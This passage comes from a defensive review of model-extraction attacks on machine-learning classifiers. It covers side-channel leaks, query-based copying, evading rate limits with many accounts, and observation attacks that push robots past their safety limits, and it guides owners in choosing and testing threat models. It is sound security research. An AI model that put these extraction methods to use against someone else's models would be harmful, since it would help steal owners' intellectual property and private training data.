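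With the generated images, their copies performed about as well as those from earlier data-free attacks but took about a hundredth of the queries. They call this attack data-free, although the generator was trained on real images. They also found that attacks worked better with data more complex than the original training set and generally worse with simpler data. Adversaries with the same label, D_n, can therefore get very different results depending on the type and complexity of their images.

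Extra data make no difference to DeepSniffer, which can use any image. They matter to an attack like DeepSteal, which recovers only some of the weight bits and has to set the rest by training. Omitting (M_o, S_p, D_p) is therefore reasonable for the two side-channel attacks in PINCH, but not for side-channel extraction in general.

More charitably, Hackett and colleagues may have chosen the triples that matched the three extraction attacks they had implemented. That would be a sensible way to limit a large experiment, but it would not show that the other triples are unimportant to a model owner.

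### Attacks that combine a leak with queries

Some attacks use a leak to make queries more informative. Coqueret and colleagues (2023) considered a device that returns only a label. Most classifiers calculate a score for each class, then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The chip handles the scores one at a time during this step, and its emissions vary with their values. The adversary can exploit this leak without knowing the rest of the architecture.

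The adversary first buys the same hardware, runs the same software framework on it and records emissions for known scores. For a classifier of handwritten digits on a small microcontroller, the researchers collected 1.9 million recordings for each of the ten scores. Because a trained network produces mostly low scores, they also modified the framework on the practice device so that high and low scores appeared equally often. During the attack, the adversary repeats each query several times and estimates the scores from the recorded emissions.

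Coqueret and colleagues used the recovered scores to create adversarial examples, and suggested that extraction attacks could use them too. The 8-bit scores in their experiment were too coarse for most methods that calculate weights directly, but KnockoffNets tolerates rounding well, so it could probably use them. An owner who returns only labels to make copying harder would lose part of that protection on a device that leaks its scores.

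In their 2024 paper, Coqueret and colleagues went further and used a leak to divide the network into layers that they could extract one at a time. They assume that the adversary knows the architecture and receives only labels. A ReLU unit is active when the sum it receives is positive and inactive when the sum is negative. The emissions reveal whether a unit is in the same state for two different inputs. By repeatedly halving the distance between an input that activates the unit and one that does not, the adversary finds an input *x* where the sum is almost exactly zero:

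$$w\cdot x+\beta = 0$$

Here *w* is the unit's weights and *β* is its bias. Each such input gives one equation, and enough equations determine the weights and bias up to a common factor. Further comparisons determine the sign of that factor, and its size does not affect the copy. Once the adversary has a whole layer, they can calculate the inputs to the next one and repeat the process. The last layer has no ReLU, so they train it on the labels.

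The researchers tested this on a shortened version of MobileNetV1, an image network designed for small devices. After about 400,000 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 88.4% of CIFAR-10 test images. A copy with the same architecture, trained only on the same queries and labels, reached 21.1%. Most of the remaining error came from the extracted copy's last layer, since replacing it with the target's last layer raised agreement to 99.56%.

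This comparison comes close to isolating model access, because the two adversaries differ only in the leak. It still exaggerates the advantage over a well-equipped API customer, because the queries were random inputs chosen to find the zero points, and such inputs are poor training examples. PINCH allows a D_n adversary to download public photographs, and using them would probably produce a copy that scores much higher than 21.1%.

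The result also assumes that one recording always reveals a unit's state correctly. In the laboratory, a single recording was right 85.9% of the time. Finding one zero point takes about 40 readings, and at that accuracy only 0.2% of the points would be correct. Taking a majority vote over 13 recordings raises the accuracy of each reading to 99.9% and the share of correct points to 96.1%. The attack would then need about five million recordings for a network with only 5,234 parameters. A network with 1.7 million parameters took about 67 million queries even with perfect readings.

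Combined attacks like this should be labelled M_o, with the outputs and query budget listed beside the label. The adversary depends on both channels, so defending either one can help. A strict query limit would stop this attack, but not DeepRecon. Coqueret and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order in which the chip computes its units, but have not tested this.

### Attacks in stages

In other cases, one attack provides what the next one needs. *Energon* (2025) describes an adversary who uses a GPU's power consumption and temperature to learn the architecture of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers then built a translation model with the same number of encoders, decoders and attention heads, the main components of a transformer. It scored 44.12 on BLEU, which measures how closely translations match reference translations, so the score does not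 show whether the copy repeats the target's mistakes.

The label for a chain of attacks should describe what the adversary has at the start. The simplest method is to write the triple for each stage and take the stronger answer to each question. For example, an adversary could run DeepSniffer to learn the architecture and then KnockoffNets to train a copy. In PINCH's terms, the first stage is (M_o, S_p, D_n) and the second is (M_h, S_n, D_p). Carrying out both requires (M_o, S_p, D_p), the strongest of the eight triples. The adversary does not need to start with anything that an earlier stage supplies, such as the architecture.

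PINCH includes one chain, in which the adversary steals a copy of a model with KnockoffNets and then attacks the copy with MiFace, the inversion attack that reconstructs a typical image of each class. MiFace starts with an image and changes it until the model assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. The result may reveal what a person in the training data looks like. Hackett and colleagues tested the chain on a three-layer network for handwritten digits and a four-layer network that recognised ten celebrities. They stole each model several times with different numbers of queries.

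The digits had clear shapes after 500 queries, and facial features began to appear after 10,000. Copies with fidelities of 0.83 and 0.95 produced images similar to those from the original models. Hackett and colleagues conclude that a partly successful theft can be enough for a further privacy attack.

The digits support this better than the faces do. The adversary started the inversion from pictures of random faces, so some facial features may have come from those pictures. Repeating the attack with the same starting faces and an untrained copy of the model would show how much the stolen model contributed. Hackett and colleagues also judged the results by comparing images and did not numerically measure how recognisable each person was.

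Fidelity predicted the inversion results poorly. For the celebrity model, fidelity levelled off after about 25,000 queries, but the reconstructed faces continued to change. The target and the copy were most similar in how they processed the same images internally at 15,000 queries, then grew less similar even as fidelity rose. Two models can therefore give similar answers while containing different information for an inversion attack to use.

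These two stages explain why PINCH labels MiFace (M_h, S_n, D_p) while ML-Doctor classes it as white-box with no auxiliary data. PINCH's label describes the adversary before the theft, who has suitable starting images, while ML-Doctor's describes only the inversion, which starts from random noise. Liu and colleagues left out a black-box version of the attack because it performs less well.

Hackett and colleagues suggest that the adversary could then use the reconstructed images to choose better queries for another theft. They did not test this third stage, and one blurred image per class is much less than the part of the dataset that D_p normally implies.

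## Choosing the threat models that fit a deployment

A model's owner rarely needs to test all eight triples, because the deployment determines who can reach the model and what they can see. The owner can start by listing what the product gives outsiders by design, such as predictions, and then what it leaks by accident, such as the time each prediction takes. The owner can shorten the first list by changing the product, but has to search for the accidental leaks. The owner then assigns a triple to each set of leaks that one adversary could exploit.

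Some triples are redundant. Knowledge of the machine doesn't help an adversary who only sends queries, so testing (M_h, S_n, D_n) also covers (M_h, S_p, D_n). An owner should remove any other triple only if something in the deployment prevents it, not because the attack looks tedious.

| Deployment | Leaks by design | Leaks by accident | Triples worth testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid cloud API | Predictions, sometimes explanations | Reply times | (M_h, S_n, D_n); (M_h, S_n, D_p); (M_o, S_p, D_n) if the times are informative |
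| Phone app | Predictions and the model file | The decrypted model in memory | (M_o, S_p, D_n); (M_h, S_n, D_n) |
| Edge device on sale | Predictions and the hardware | Power use, emissions, memory traffic | (M_o, S_p, D_n); (M_h, S_n, D_n) |
| Shared server | The type of machine; predictions if there is an API | Cache contents, GPU activity | (M_o, S_p, D_n), and the API's triples if it has one |
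| Robot in public | Its movements | Sensor logs, a leaked simulator | (M_h, S_n, D_n) and (M_h, S_n, D_p), both without queries |

### A paid cloud API

Anyone can collect public images of the kind an API classifies, so (M_h, S_n, D_n) always applies. Whether to add D_p depends on where the training data came from. The hospital with the pneumonia classifier should add it if other clinics supplied some of the X-rays.

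The query budget should cover all the accounts an adversary can use. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, note that adversaries can evade rate limits by distributing their queries, and can use several service tiers to get different levels of detail. If the hospital allows 1,000 queries a day for each account, an adversary with 20 accounts can send 600,000 in 30 days. The test should also assume the most detailed output that any tier provides.

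Reply times matter less for a busy service, where network delays and other customers' requests obscure them. The owner can check this from outside the service by timing two models of different depths.

### How much access owners give

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, direct messages and online communities, and used an anonymous questionnaire with 43 questions. About half of the respondents had models in production, and about three quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe.

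Most respondents either let outsiders query the model and see its outputs (32.8%) or gave them no access (25.1%). Another 7.4% accepted queries but did not show the outputs, and 25.1% left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered. Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that respondents allow with the number that attacks need, using 40 papers from an earlier survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber.

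| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

They conclude that research often assumes an impractical number of queries, and recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100. The totals support this: the attacks in 35 of the 40 papers need at least 100 queries, and only 28.9% of respondents allow that many. But comparing the table row by row exaggerates the mismatch, because an owner who sets no limit also permits an attack with 50,000 queries. Between 16.7% and 24.1% of respondents would permit that attack.

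A more serious limitation for paid services is that the survey treated clients as a separate group from outsiders, so some respondents may have left out paying customers, the most obvious adversaries of a paid API. The survey also doesn't show whether the outputs were labels or probabilities. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask, but found in trials that the question was too specific for such a varied sample. They add that the answers cover only channels practitioners know about, so the real exposure may be higher.

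Later evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports the concerns of eight participants but not their access rules. Only one thought an attacker might reverse engineer the model, while five thought an attacker might poison its training data. Eight people are too few to show that practitioners have stopped worrying about extraction.

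### A model inside a phone app

Nayan and colleagues divide model extraction from devices into four types of threat. They also tried to reproduce published attacks, giving two graduate students up to a week for each project with available code.

| Threat | What the adversary does | Triple | Attacks reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-based | Takes the model file out of the app | (M_o, S_p, D_n) | 3 of 4 |
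| Device-based | Runs the app and copies the model from memory | (M_o, S_p, D_n) | 1 of 2, both also counted as app-based |
| Communication-based | Records cache use, memory traffic, power or emissions | (M_o, S_p, D_n), or D_p for DeepSteal | 2 of 14 |
| Model-based | Sends inputs and trains a copy on the outputs | (M_h, S_n, D_n) or (M_h, S_n, D_p) | 3 of 7 |

Three of the four threats normally get the same triple, even though an attacker can unpack a file in minutes but needs a laboratory to measure emissions. An owner should therefore write the type of threat beside the triple. The triple is still useful for the model-based threat, because Nayan and colleagues' categories do not distinguish adversaries by the data they hold.

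They reproduced eight of 25 attacks. This result reflects the availability of software more than the attacks themselves, since 15 of the 25 had no public code. They could not reproduce DeepRecon, although Hackett and colleagues had run it on four processors.

Nayan and colleagues then tried some of the attacks on models from real apps. They collected about 210,000 Android apps, which contained 16,500 models, or 3,000 after removing duplicates. The app-based attack recovered 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the unique ones in plaintext, so unprotected models are more likely to appear in several apps. Some of these may be free public models, so the share of valuable models lost is probably lower than these percentages.

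The other attacks recovered nothing from these models. The researchers tried the device-based attack on ten models, chosen at random from 27 encrypted ones in suitable formats, and got no complete model. Some apps resisted the monitoring tool, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before running the model. DeepSniffer matched its published results on the original models but couldn't process the log files from real models. ML-Doctor couldn't load any of the eight models in its format.

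Earlier studies had more success with protected models. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), one of them found that 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected and that 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. A later tool, DeMistify, automated the process and ran 82.73% of the models. The failures that Nayan and colleagues met would also hinder an adversary less if they were targeting a single app, since a competitor who wants one bank's model, for example, can open an account there.

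Nayan and colleagues doubt that query attacks are practical on devices, because 10,000 queries would noticeably increase power use and a defender might stop them. This is a good objection if the phone belongs to someone else, but anyone can install the app on their own phone, where no one else would notice the extra power use. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, observe that watching a model run is practical on the attacker's own device but a much stronger assumption on another user's.

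Models built into the operating system may be just as exposed. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and fragments from Apple devices and system images, some of them identical copies, and found readable parameters in 368. They also converted 155 compiled models into a form that standard tools can load and run. Apple distributes the system images publicly, so an adversary can get many of the collected files without owning a device.

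If a model's file is readable, an attacker can simply copy it, so there is no extraction attack to test. The owner has to decide whether the model is worth hiding, and a spam filter may not be. If the owner encrypts the file, the device-based threat is the next one to test. If the model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that other software can't read, the remaining threats to test are side channels and queries.

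### An edge device an adversary can buy

A smart camera differs from a phone app mainly in its hardware, which the buyer can open and measure. The maker should test (M_o, S_p, D_n), assuming the attacker has a second camera to practice on. Architectures leak more readily than weights, so the test should then use queries to train a copy of the recovered architecture.

The maker cannot count queries on a device that works offline. A camera that processes ten images a second can answer 864,000 queries a day, so the 8.8 million queries in Nguyen and colleagues' data-free attack would take just over ten days. This assumes the adversary can feed images directly to the processor, because showing them to the camera on a screen would distort them. Some cameras also give the adversary less information than a label, such as only whether an alarm sounds.

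Firmware updates deserve a separate check. If the maker publishes an update containing the unencrypted model, the adversary can skip the hardware altogether.

### A server shared with other tenants

On a shared server, the choice of threat model depends first on whether another tenant's program can run on the same physical machine. If it can, (M_o, S_p, D_n) applies, since a tenant can usually identify the processor. If the owner rents the whole machine, the co-located adversary can be ruled out unless someone has broken into the server.

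Tenants in separate virtual machines normally load their own copies of the framework's files, which blocks DeepRecon unless the host merges identical memory pages. However, Nayan and colleagues list another cache attack, GANRED, that doesn't need shared memory, so ruling out DeepRecon doesn't rule out the threat model.

Nayan and colleagues question how often side-channel extraction could happen in practice, because the adversary must get onto the same machine as the model and then store or send out what they record, which increases the risk of discovery. They knew of no industry defences against it. If the model also has a public API, the owner should test against a tenant who uses both the API and the side channel.

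### A robot whose behaviour people can watch

A robot's controller is often a policy, a function that chooses an action based on the robot's state, such as its position and speed. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, presented the first extraction attack on these policies. Their adversary runs the target in its normal environment and sees the states and actions, but not the probability of each action. The adversary also doesn't know the architecture or the training algorithm. For states *s*₁ to *s*_T, let *a*ᵢ* be the target's actions, *a*ᵢ the copy's and *r* the reward. The attack succeeds within tolerances *δ* and *ξ* if

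$$\left|\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i^*)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i)\Big]\right|\le\delta$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(\{a_1^*,\dots,a_T^*\},\{a_1,\dots,a_T\})\big]\le\xi$$

where *d* is the distance between the two distributions of actions. The first condition corresponds to accuracy and the second to fidelity. One of the test tasks, Cart-Pole, is to balance a pole on a moving cart, with one point for every step that the pole stays up. If the target lasts 200 steps and the copy 195, the copy is only five points worse, but it may be pushing the cart quite differently.

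Chen and colleagues' attack first identifies the target's training algorithm. They trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of actions. In Cart-Pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then trained a copy of the target by imitation. One network chooses actions, a second is trained to distinguish them from the target's, and the first is trained until the second can no longer do so.

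The first attempt to copy a target trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed, but a later attempt earned the same reward as the target. That copy's action probabilities were very close to the target's in 97% of states. Copies trained with the wrong algorithm rarely earned high rewards. These imitation results come only from Cart-Pole, which has two possible actions, so they are weak evidence about a delivery robot.

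Chen and colleagues' adversary also has the target's environment, which a bystander would not, and needs it to train the 250 policies and the copy. For a delivery robot, this means having a realistic simulator. In reinforcement learning the environment generates the training data, so an adversary who has it can produce a shadow dataset and counts as D_p. A bystander with a video camera is closer to D_n and can't see the robot's battery level or destination. Chen and colleagues suggest that an adversary could ignore the hidden parts of the state, but they did not test this.

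Hackett and colleagues' definitions don't quite fit the bystander, who neither sends inputs nor reads a leak from the hardware. M_h with a query budget of zero comes closest, because the bystander sees only the model's outputs. Instead of a query count, the threat model should give the number of hours or journeys recorded. Grosse and colleagues found that about 10% of their respondents showed outsiders the outputs without accepting queries from them, and they recommend more research on this setting.

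*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work on extracting reinforcement learning policies as limited. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents an attack that trains a surrogate policy from recordings of safe behaviour, without querying the target. The adversary uses the surrogate to find altered sensor readings that make the robot break its safety limits. Even a poor copy of the policy may be good enough for this attack, so the owner should measure how often the altered readings also work on the real robot. If an adversary can buy the robot, the owner should test it under the same threat model as an edge device whose buyer is the adversary.

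### A realistic adversary or the strongest plausible one

The triples do not specify how capable each adversary should be. The hospital could simulate an attack by a rival with public X-rays and one account, or by a clinic with 2,000 of the hospital's own X-rays, 20 accounts and knowledge of the architecture. The rival's attack is a better guide to present risk, while the clinic's attack tests a defence better.

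Present risk depends on how likely an attempt is, how likely it is to succeed and how much a success would cost the owner. Suppose the hospital expects a 5% chance of a serious attempt each year and a loss of $2 million if it succeeds. If the realistic rival succeeds 20% of the time, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. If the hospital tested only the clinic, it might find a 90% success rate and expect to lose $90,000 a year, which could persuade it to buy a defence that costs more than it saves. Grosse and colleagues similarly argue that attackers act only if the benefit exceeds the cost, and that defenders should spend on the same basis.

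A defence should be tested against the strongest plausible adversary, because it has to keep working after the adversary learns more. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on today's query limits, because owners can easily change them. Cryptographers assume that an adversary knows everything about a system except the key, and a model's owner can likewise assume that the architecture and hardware will become known. One defence that Chen and colleagues propose, training the policy with a secret algorithm, might stop an adversary who has to guess the algorithm, but that result would not show whether the defence still works once an employee reveals it.

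Some adversaries cannot count as plausible, such as one who already has the weights. Given Shafran and colleagues' results, an adversary with the full labelled training set is worth testing only if the goal is fidelity. There may also be no single strongest adversary. For example, the former employee knows the server, while the clinic has the X-rays. An adversary with both advantages is realistic only if the two might cooperate.

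When the budget allows, it makes sense to start with the strongest plausible adversary. If the attack succeeds, the tester can remove one advantage at a time, first the extra accounts and then the hospital's own X-rays, until the attack fails. This shows which condition the model's protection depends on, and the owner can judge how long that condition is likely to last.

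## Setting up and running an assessment

To test a chosen triple, the owner simulates the adversary it describes and gives the attack only what the threat model allows. The owner's staff already know the architecture, the training data and the hardware, so they can easily use some of that knowledge in the attack by accident. It helps if one person keeps the target model and the scoring images and another runs the attack with only the permitted items.

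| Answer | What the test adversary receives | What the tester withholds |
|---|---|---|
| M_h | The product's real outputs, with the same rounding, up to the query budget | Weights, internal values and reply times |
| M_o | Recordings from the named channel, plus outputs if the attack uses them | Anything the channel would not reveal |
| S_p | The named details, such as the CPU and framework version, and any practice machine the threat model includes | Other details of the machine |
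| S_n | Nothing about the machine | Its make and framework, and recordings from similar machines |
| D_p | A stated number of training or shadow images, normally without labels | The rest of the dataset |
| D_n | Public or generated images | All of the owner's images |

The scoring images should be typical of what customers send, and they must not have been used to train the target or the copy. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* used 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for scoring. An owner with a finished model can't divide the data this way. The hospital with the pneumonia classifier could instead use X-rays taken since training, giving some to the test adversary and keeping the rest for scoring. All of a patient's X-rays should go in the same group. Public collections may contain images from the target's training data, so Oliynyk and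 colleagues recommend checking for overlaps in their review of 47 papers. They also advise leaving a standard test set unmodified, so that results remain comparable with earlier work.

The adversary can't use the scoring images to choose the copy's settings, such as its learning rate, and needs separate validation images. Scores on the two sets can differ widely. In one experiment in *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, a copy trained on generated images agreed with the target on 97.5% of the adversary's own validation images but only 74.0% of the real test images. With images from the related dataset CINIC-10, the adversary would have underestimated the copy, because agreement was 83.5% on the validation images and 91.8% on the test images.

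### The PINCH experiments

Hackett and colleagues used PINCH to run KnockoffNets, DeepSniffer and DeepRecon against 92 target models built from 21 architectures and four datasets. They ran KnockoffNets on only 16 of the architectures and used the fourth dataset, of celebrity faces, only for the inversion experiment. PINCH reads the settings for each experiment from a file, which makes the experiment easier to repeat. It can run several KnockoffNets attacks at once on separate GPUs, but it runs side-channel attacks alone because other programs would add noise.

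The other three datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs) and a subset of ImageNet. DenseNet161 was the easiest architecture to copy on all three.

| Dataset | Classes | Queries | Queries per class | Passes through the data to train the copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 20 | 0.52 |
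| ImageNet | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80 | 100 | 0.29 |

Hackett and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the growing complexity of the datasets. That is plausible, but every column in the table changes from row to row. The researchers also trained the MNIST and CIFAR-100 targets themselves, starting from ImageNet weights, but downloaded the ImageNet targets. The table can't show how much each difference contributed to the falling scores.

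Hackett and colleagues also varied the number of classes with the query budget fixed at 80,000. DenseNet161's fidelity fell from 0.41 with ten ImageNet classes to 0.29 with 1,000. A drop is expected, but 0.41 is a poor result for ten classes, where random guessing would score about 0.1. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 0.79 on CIFAR-10, another ten-class task, with only 1,000 queries. The ImageNet result may be lower because there were too few different images. The ImageNet subset averages 80 training images per class, so ten classes would supply about 800, and Hackett and colleagues do not explain where the other queries came from.

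The lowest scores were for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, between 0 and 0.18 across the three datasets.

### Changing one answer at a time

If two test adversaries differ only in the output they receive, the hospital can attribute the difference in their scores to the output. Everything else has to stay the same, including the number of images, the copy's starting weights and the effort spent on tuning it. Suppose instead that an adversary with probabilities and the hospital's own X-rays succeeds, while another with labels and X-rays from elsewhere fails. The hospital then can't tell whether to withhold the probabilities or guard the X-rays.

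This approach can miss effects that appear only in combination. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies of two ResNet-34 targets from scratch. The first target was also trained from scratch, and the second was pre-trained on ImageNet. With 45,000 original images, fidelity was 91.4% for the first target and 90.3% for the second. With 45,000 generated images, it was 68.3% and 51.0%. A tester who used only original images would have concluded that the target's pre-training hardly mattered.

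### Which assumptions matter most

That study is the most systematic test so far of how an adversary's assumptions affect the result. Its three CIFAR-10 targets are SimpleNet, a small network with 91.8% accuracy, and the two versions of ResNet-34, one trained from scratch (93.6%) and one pre-trained (97.1%). Oliynyk and colleagues attacked each target with every combination of three architectures for the copy, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries, for a total of 180 attacks per target.

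The table gives fidelity for some of the attacks on the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with randomly chosen queries.

| Copy | Images | 1,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Original (CIFAR-10) | 78.7% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Original (CIFAR-10) | 82.5% | 93.4% |
| SimpleNet | Original (CIFAR-10) | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Related (CINIC-10) | 71.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Generated | 66.3% | 77.3% |

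Knowing the target's exact architecture helped little. ResNet-18 produced a better copy than ResNet-34 with 1,000 queries, and the two performed almost identically with 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that an adversary choose an architecture to suit the amount and complexity of their data, regardless of the target's architecture. SimpleNet did much worse with few queries, but its copies were trained from scratch while both ResNets were pre-trained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of architecture and pre-training.

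The source of the images mattered more. Related images were 11 points behind the original ones with 1,000 queries and under four points behind with 45,000. Generated images were 16 points behind at both budgets.

Choosing queries carefully helped most at medium budgets. In active learning, the adversary uses the partly trained copy to pick the next images, favouring those that are hard for it to classify. With 10,000 generated images, this raised the fidelity of ResNet-18 copies by three to five points. With 1,000 or 5,000, the effect ranged from a two-point loss to a three-point gain, perhaps because the early copy was too poor to be a reliable guide to which images would be useful.

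The target's own accuracy also affects the score. If the target is right on a share *a* of the test images, and the copy reproduces a share *c* of its correct predictions and *m* of its mistakes, then

$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,m$$

For a SimpleNet copy of SimpleNet trained with 45,000 original images, this gives 0.918 × 0.948 + 0.082 × 0.436 = 0.906. Across the three targets, copies with the same architecture reproduced 95% to 98% of the target's correct predictions but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. A target that makes few mistakes is therefore easier to copy faithfully. Fidelity tends to stay below the target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe that accuracy as a limit, but one of their copies of SimpleNet slightly exceeded it, with 91.95% fidelity against 91.76% accuracy.

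This affects how to interpret PINCH's CIFAR-100 results. Hackett and colleagues report accuracy for three of those targets, which were only 54% to 61% accurate. A copy that reproduced 80% of a target's correct predictions and 30% of its mistakes would have a fidelity of 0.61 if the target were 61% accurate, and 0.78 if it were 95% accurate. The copies of the three targets were 44% to 48% accurate, or 72% to 83% as accurate as their targets, which is a better result for a thief than a fidelity near 0.5 suggests.

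Oliynyk and colleagues report no repeated runs, and some of their results look noisy. In one series with generated images, fidelity fell from 72.1% with 5,000 queries to 69.2% with 20,000, then rose to 74.0% with 45,000. The 16-point gap between original and generated images is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but differences of two or three points may be. Every target returned only labels, so the study does not measure what an owner gains by withholding probabilities.

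### A small design for an image classifier

The hospital could start with an adversary who receives only labels, has public X-rays from another country and does not know the architecture. In the PINCH scheme, this setting is (M_h, S_n, D_n). The next three settings each change one condition, and the last changes all three. The fidelities below are invented to show how the hospital would read the results.

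| Setting | Output | Images | Copy's architecture | Fidelity, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Label | Public X-rays | Different from the target's | 78% |
| More output | Probabilities | Public X-rays | Different | 81% |
| Better data | Label | Hospital's X-rays, unseen in training | Different | 88% |
| Known architecture | Label | Public X-rays | Same | 79% |
| All three | Probabilities | Hospital's X-rays, unseen in training | Same | 90% |

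Running each of the five settings five times at each query budget (200, 1,000 and 5,000) requires training 75 copies. Every copy should start from weights pre-trained on the same dataset. Validation queries count toward the budget. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) sets aside 500 of 5,000 queries for validation.

The hospital also needs the score of a copy that has learned nothing. If the target classifies 70% of the scoring X-rays as healthy, a copy that always answers "healthy" has a fidelity of 70%. In that case, the baseline adversary's 78% is only 8 percentage points better than the score of a copy that has learned nothing.

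Each run should use different starting weights and a different random selection of images. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in two settings, each with *R* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{R}}$$

With five runs per setting and a standard deviation of two points in each, the standard error of the difference between two settings is about 1.3 points. The one-point gain from knowing the architecture could easily be chance, the three-point gain from probabilities is uncertain, and the ten-point gain from the hospital's own X-rays is clear. The separate gains add up to 14 points, but the adversary with all three advantages gained only 12. That difference is too small to tell whether the advantages overlap. A larger one would justify testing the three remaining combinations.

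In this example, the hospital would benefit more from protecting its X-rays than from withholding probabilities. That ranking could change with the budget, so the hospital should compare the settings at all three budgets.

The hospital can keep the same target throughout because it is assessing only one model. A researcher making a claim about an architecture should train several targets, since two models with the same design and task may not be equally easy to copy. When Atli and colleagues repeated the original KnockoffNets experiment on retina scans, their copy kept 75% of its target's accuracy, compared with 82% in the original. They attribute the difference to how the two targets labelled the images.

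Copies with similar fidelity can also disagree with one another. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, researchers extracted a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They then made thousands of versions of the copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. Among the least altered versions, some disagreed with the copy on 8% to 10% of people, and 20% to 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one version. The second range partly reflects the number of versions, since a person is counted even if only one version in 5,000 disagrees. The researchers altered a single copy and did not repeat the attack. Even so, an owner worried about reconnaissance should save the predictions from every run and count how often the copies share the target's mistakes.

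The same design works for a side-channel attack, with recordings in place of queries. Hackett and colleagues ran DeepSniffer 25 times on each target but report no repeated runs for KnockoffNets.

### Reading a low score

Hackett and colleagues take the low scores for ViT-B/16 and other recent designs as a sign that complex architectures can hinder an adversary, but their results do not rule out poor training of the copies. On MNIST, random guessing gives a fidelity of about 0.1 and several older architectures scored above 0.9, so a copy that scored 0.18 or less had learned almost nothing. The researchers trained every architecture with the same learning rate and batch size, which may suit a transformer poorly. They also do not make clear whether the copies were pre-trained, and a transformer trained from scratch generally needs far more than 80,000 images. Problems with the target model may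 also have contributed to the low scores, but the researchers do not report its accuracy.

Raj and Varma found the opposite pattern with a better-equipped adversary. Their copy was ViT-L/16, a larger transformer pretrained on 14 million images, and they adjusted only its last layer. Using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and only the labels returned by the target model, the copy agreed with a ViT-L/16 classifier of CIFAR-10 images 94.3% of the time, but with a ResNet-18 classifier 73.2%.

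The copy's architecture could change how resistant a model appears to extraction. A ResNet-34 copy of a ViT-B/16 indoor-scene classifier reached 25.4% agreement with it, while a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.8%. A tester who tried only ResNet-34 would have greatly overestimated the target's resistance. Using the target's own architecture, as the adversary in PINCH does, can also lead to an overestimate. A ResNet-18 copy of a ResNet-18 classifier for 256 kinds of object reached 25.3% agreement, while a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.2%.

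Raj and Varma conclude that classifiers built on large pre-trained models are easier to steal, but their evidence is mixed. Their ViT-L/16 target was 97.6% accurate and their ResNet-18 target only 80.7%, which could explain much of the difference in agreement. When they trained all the layers of the CIFAR-10 targets, accuracies were similar and the pattern largely disappeared. Agreement was 93% to 94% for the three larger ResNets, 94.0% for a small transformer and 91.1% for ViT-B/16. For indoor scenes, agreement was still higher for the transformers (54% to 56%) than for the ResNets (41% to 49%).

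PINCH's results from 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence about a classifier built today. They cover designs published by 2022, with at most 198 million parameters, and an adversary who copies each target using the target's own architecture. They do not show how well the same targets would resist an adversary who starts with a stronger pre-trained network.

An owner who gets a low score can check the other explanations before concluding that the model is resistant.

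| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The target is inaccurate | Measure its accuracy on the scoring images | Accuracy is low, and the copy's accuracy is close to it |
| The copy cannot learn the task | Train the same network on the owner's correctly labelled images | It still performs poorly |
| The budget is too small | Plot fidelity against the number of queries | Fidelity is still rising at the largest budget |
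| The attack does not suit the target | Try a larger pre-trained network, then a different attack | Fidelity rises sharply |

A curve may level off because the adversary has run out of useful images, even though other images would reveal more about the target. Repeating the test with images closer to the training data would show whether this is the case.

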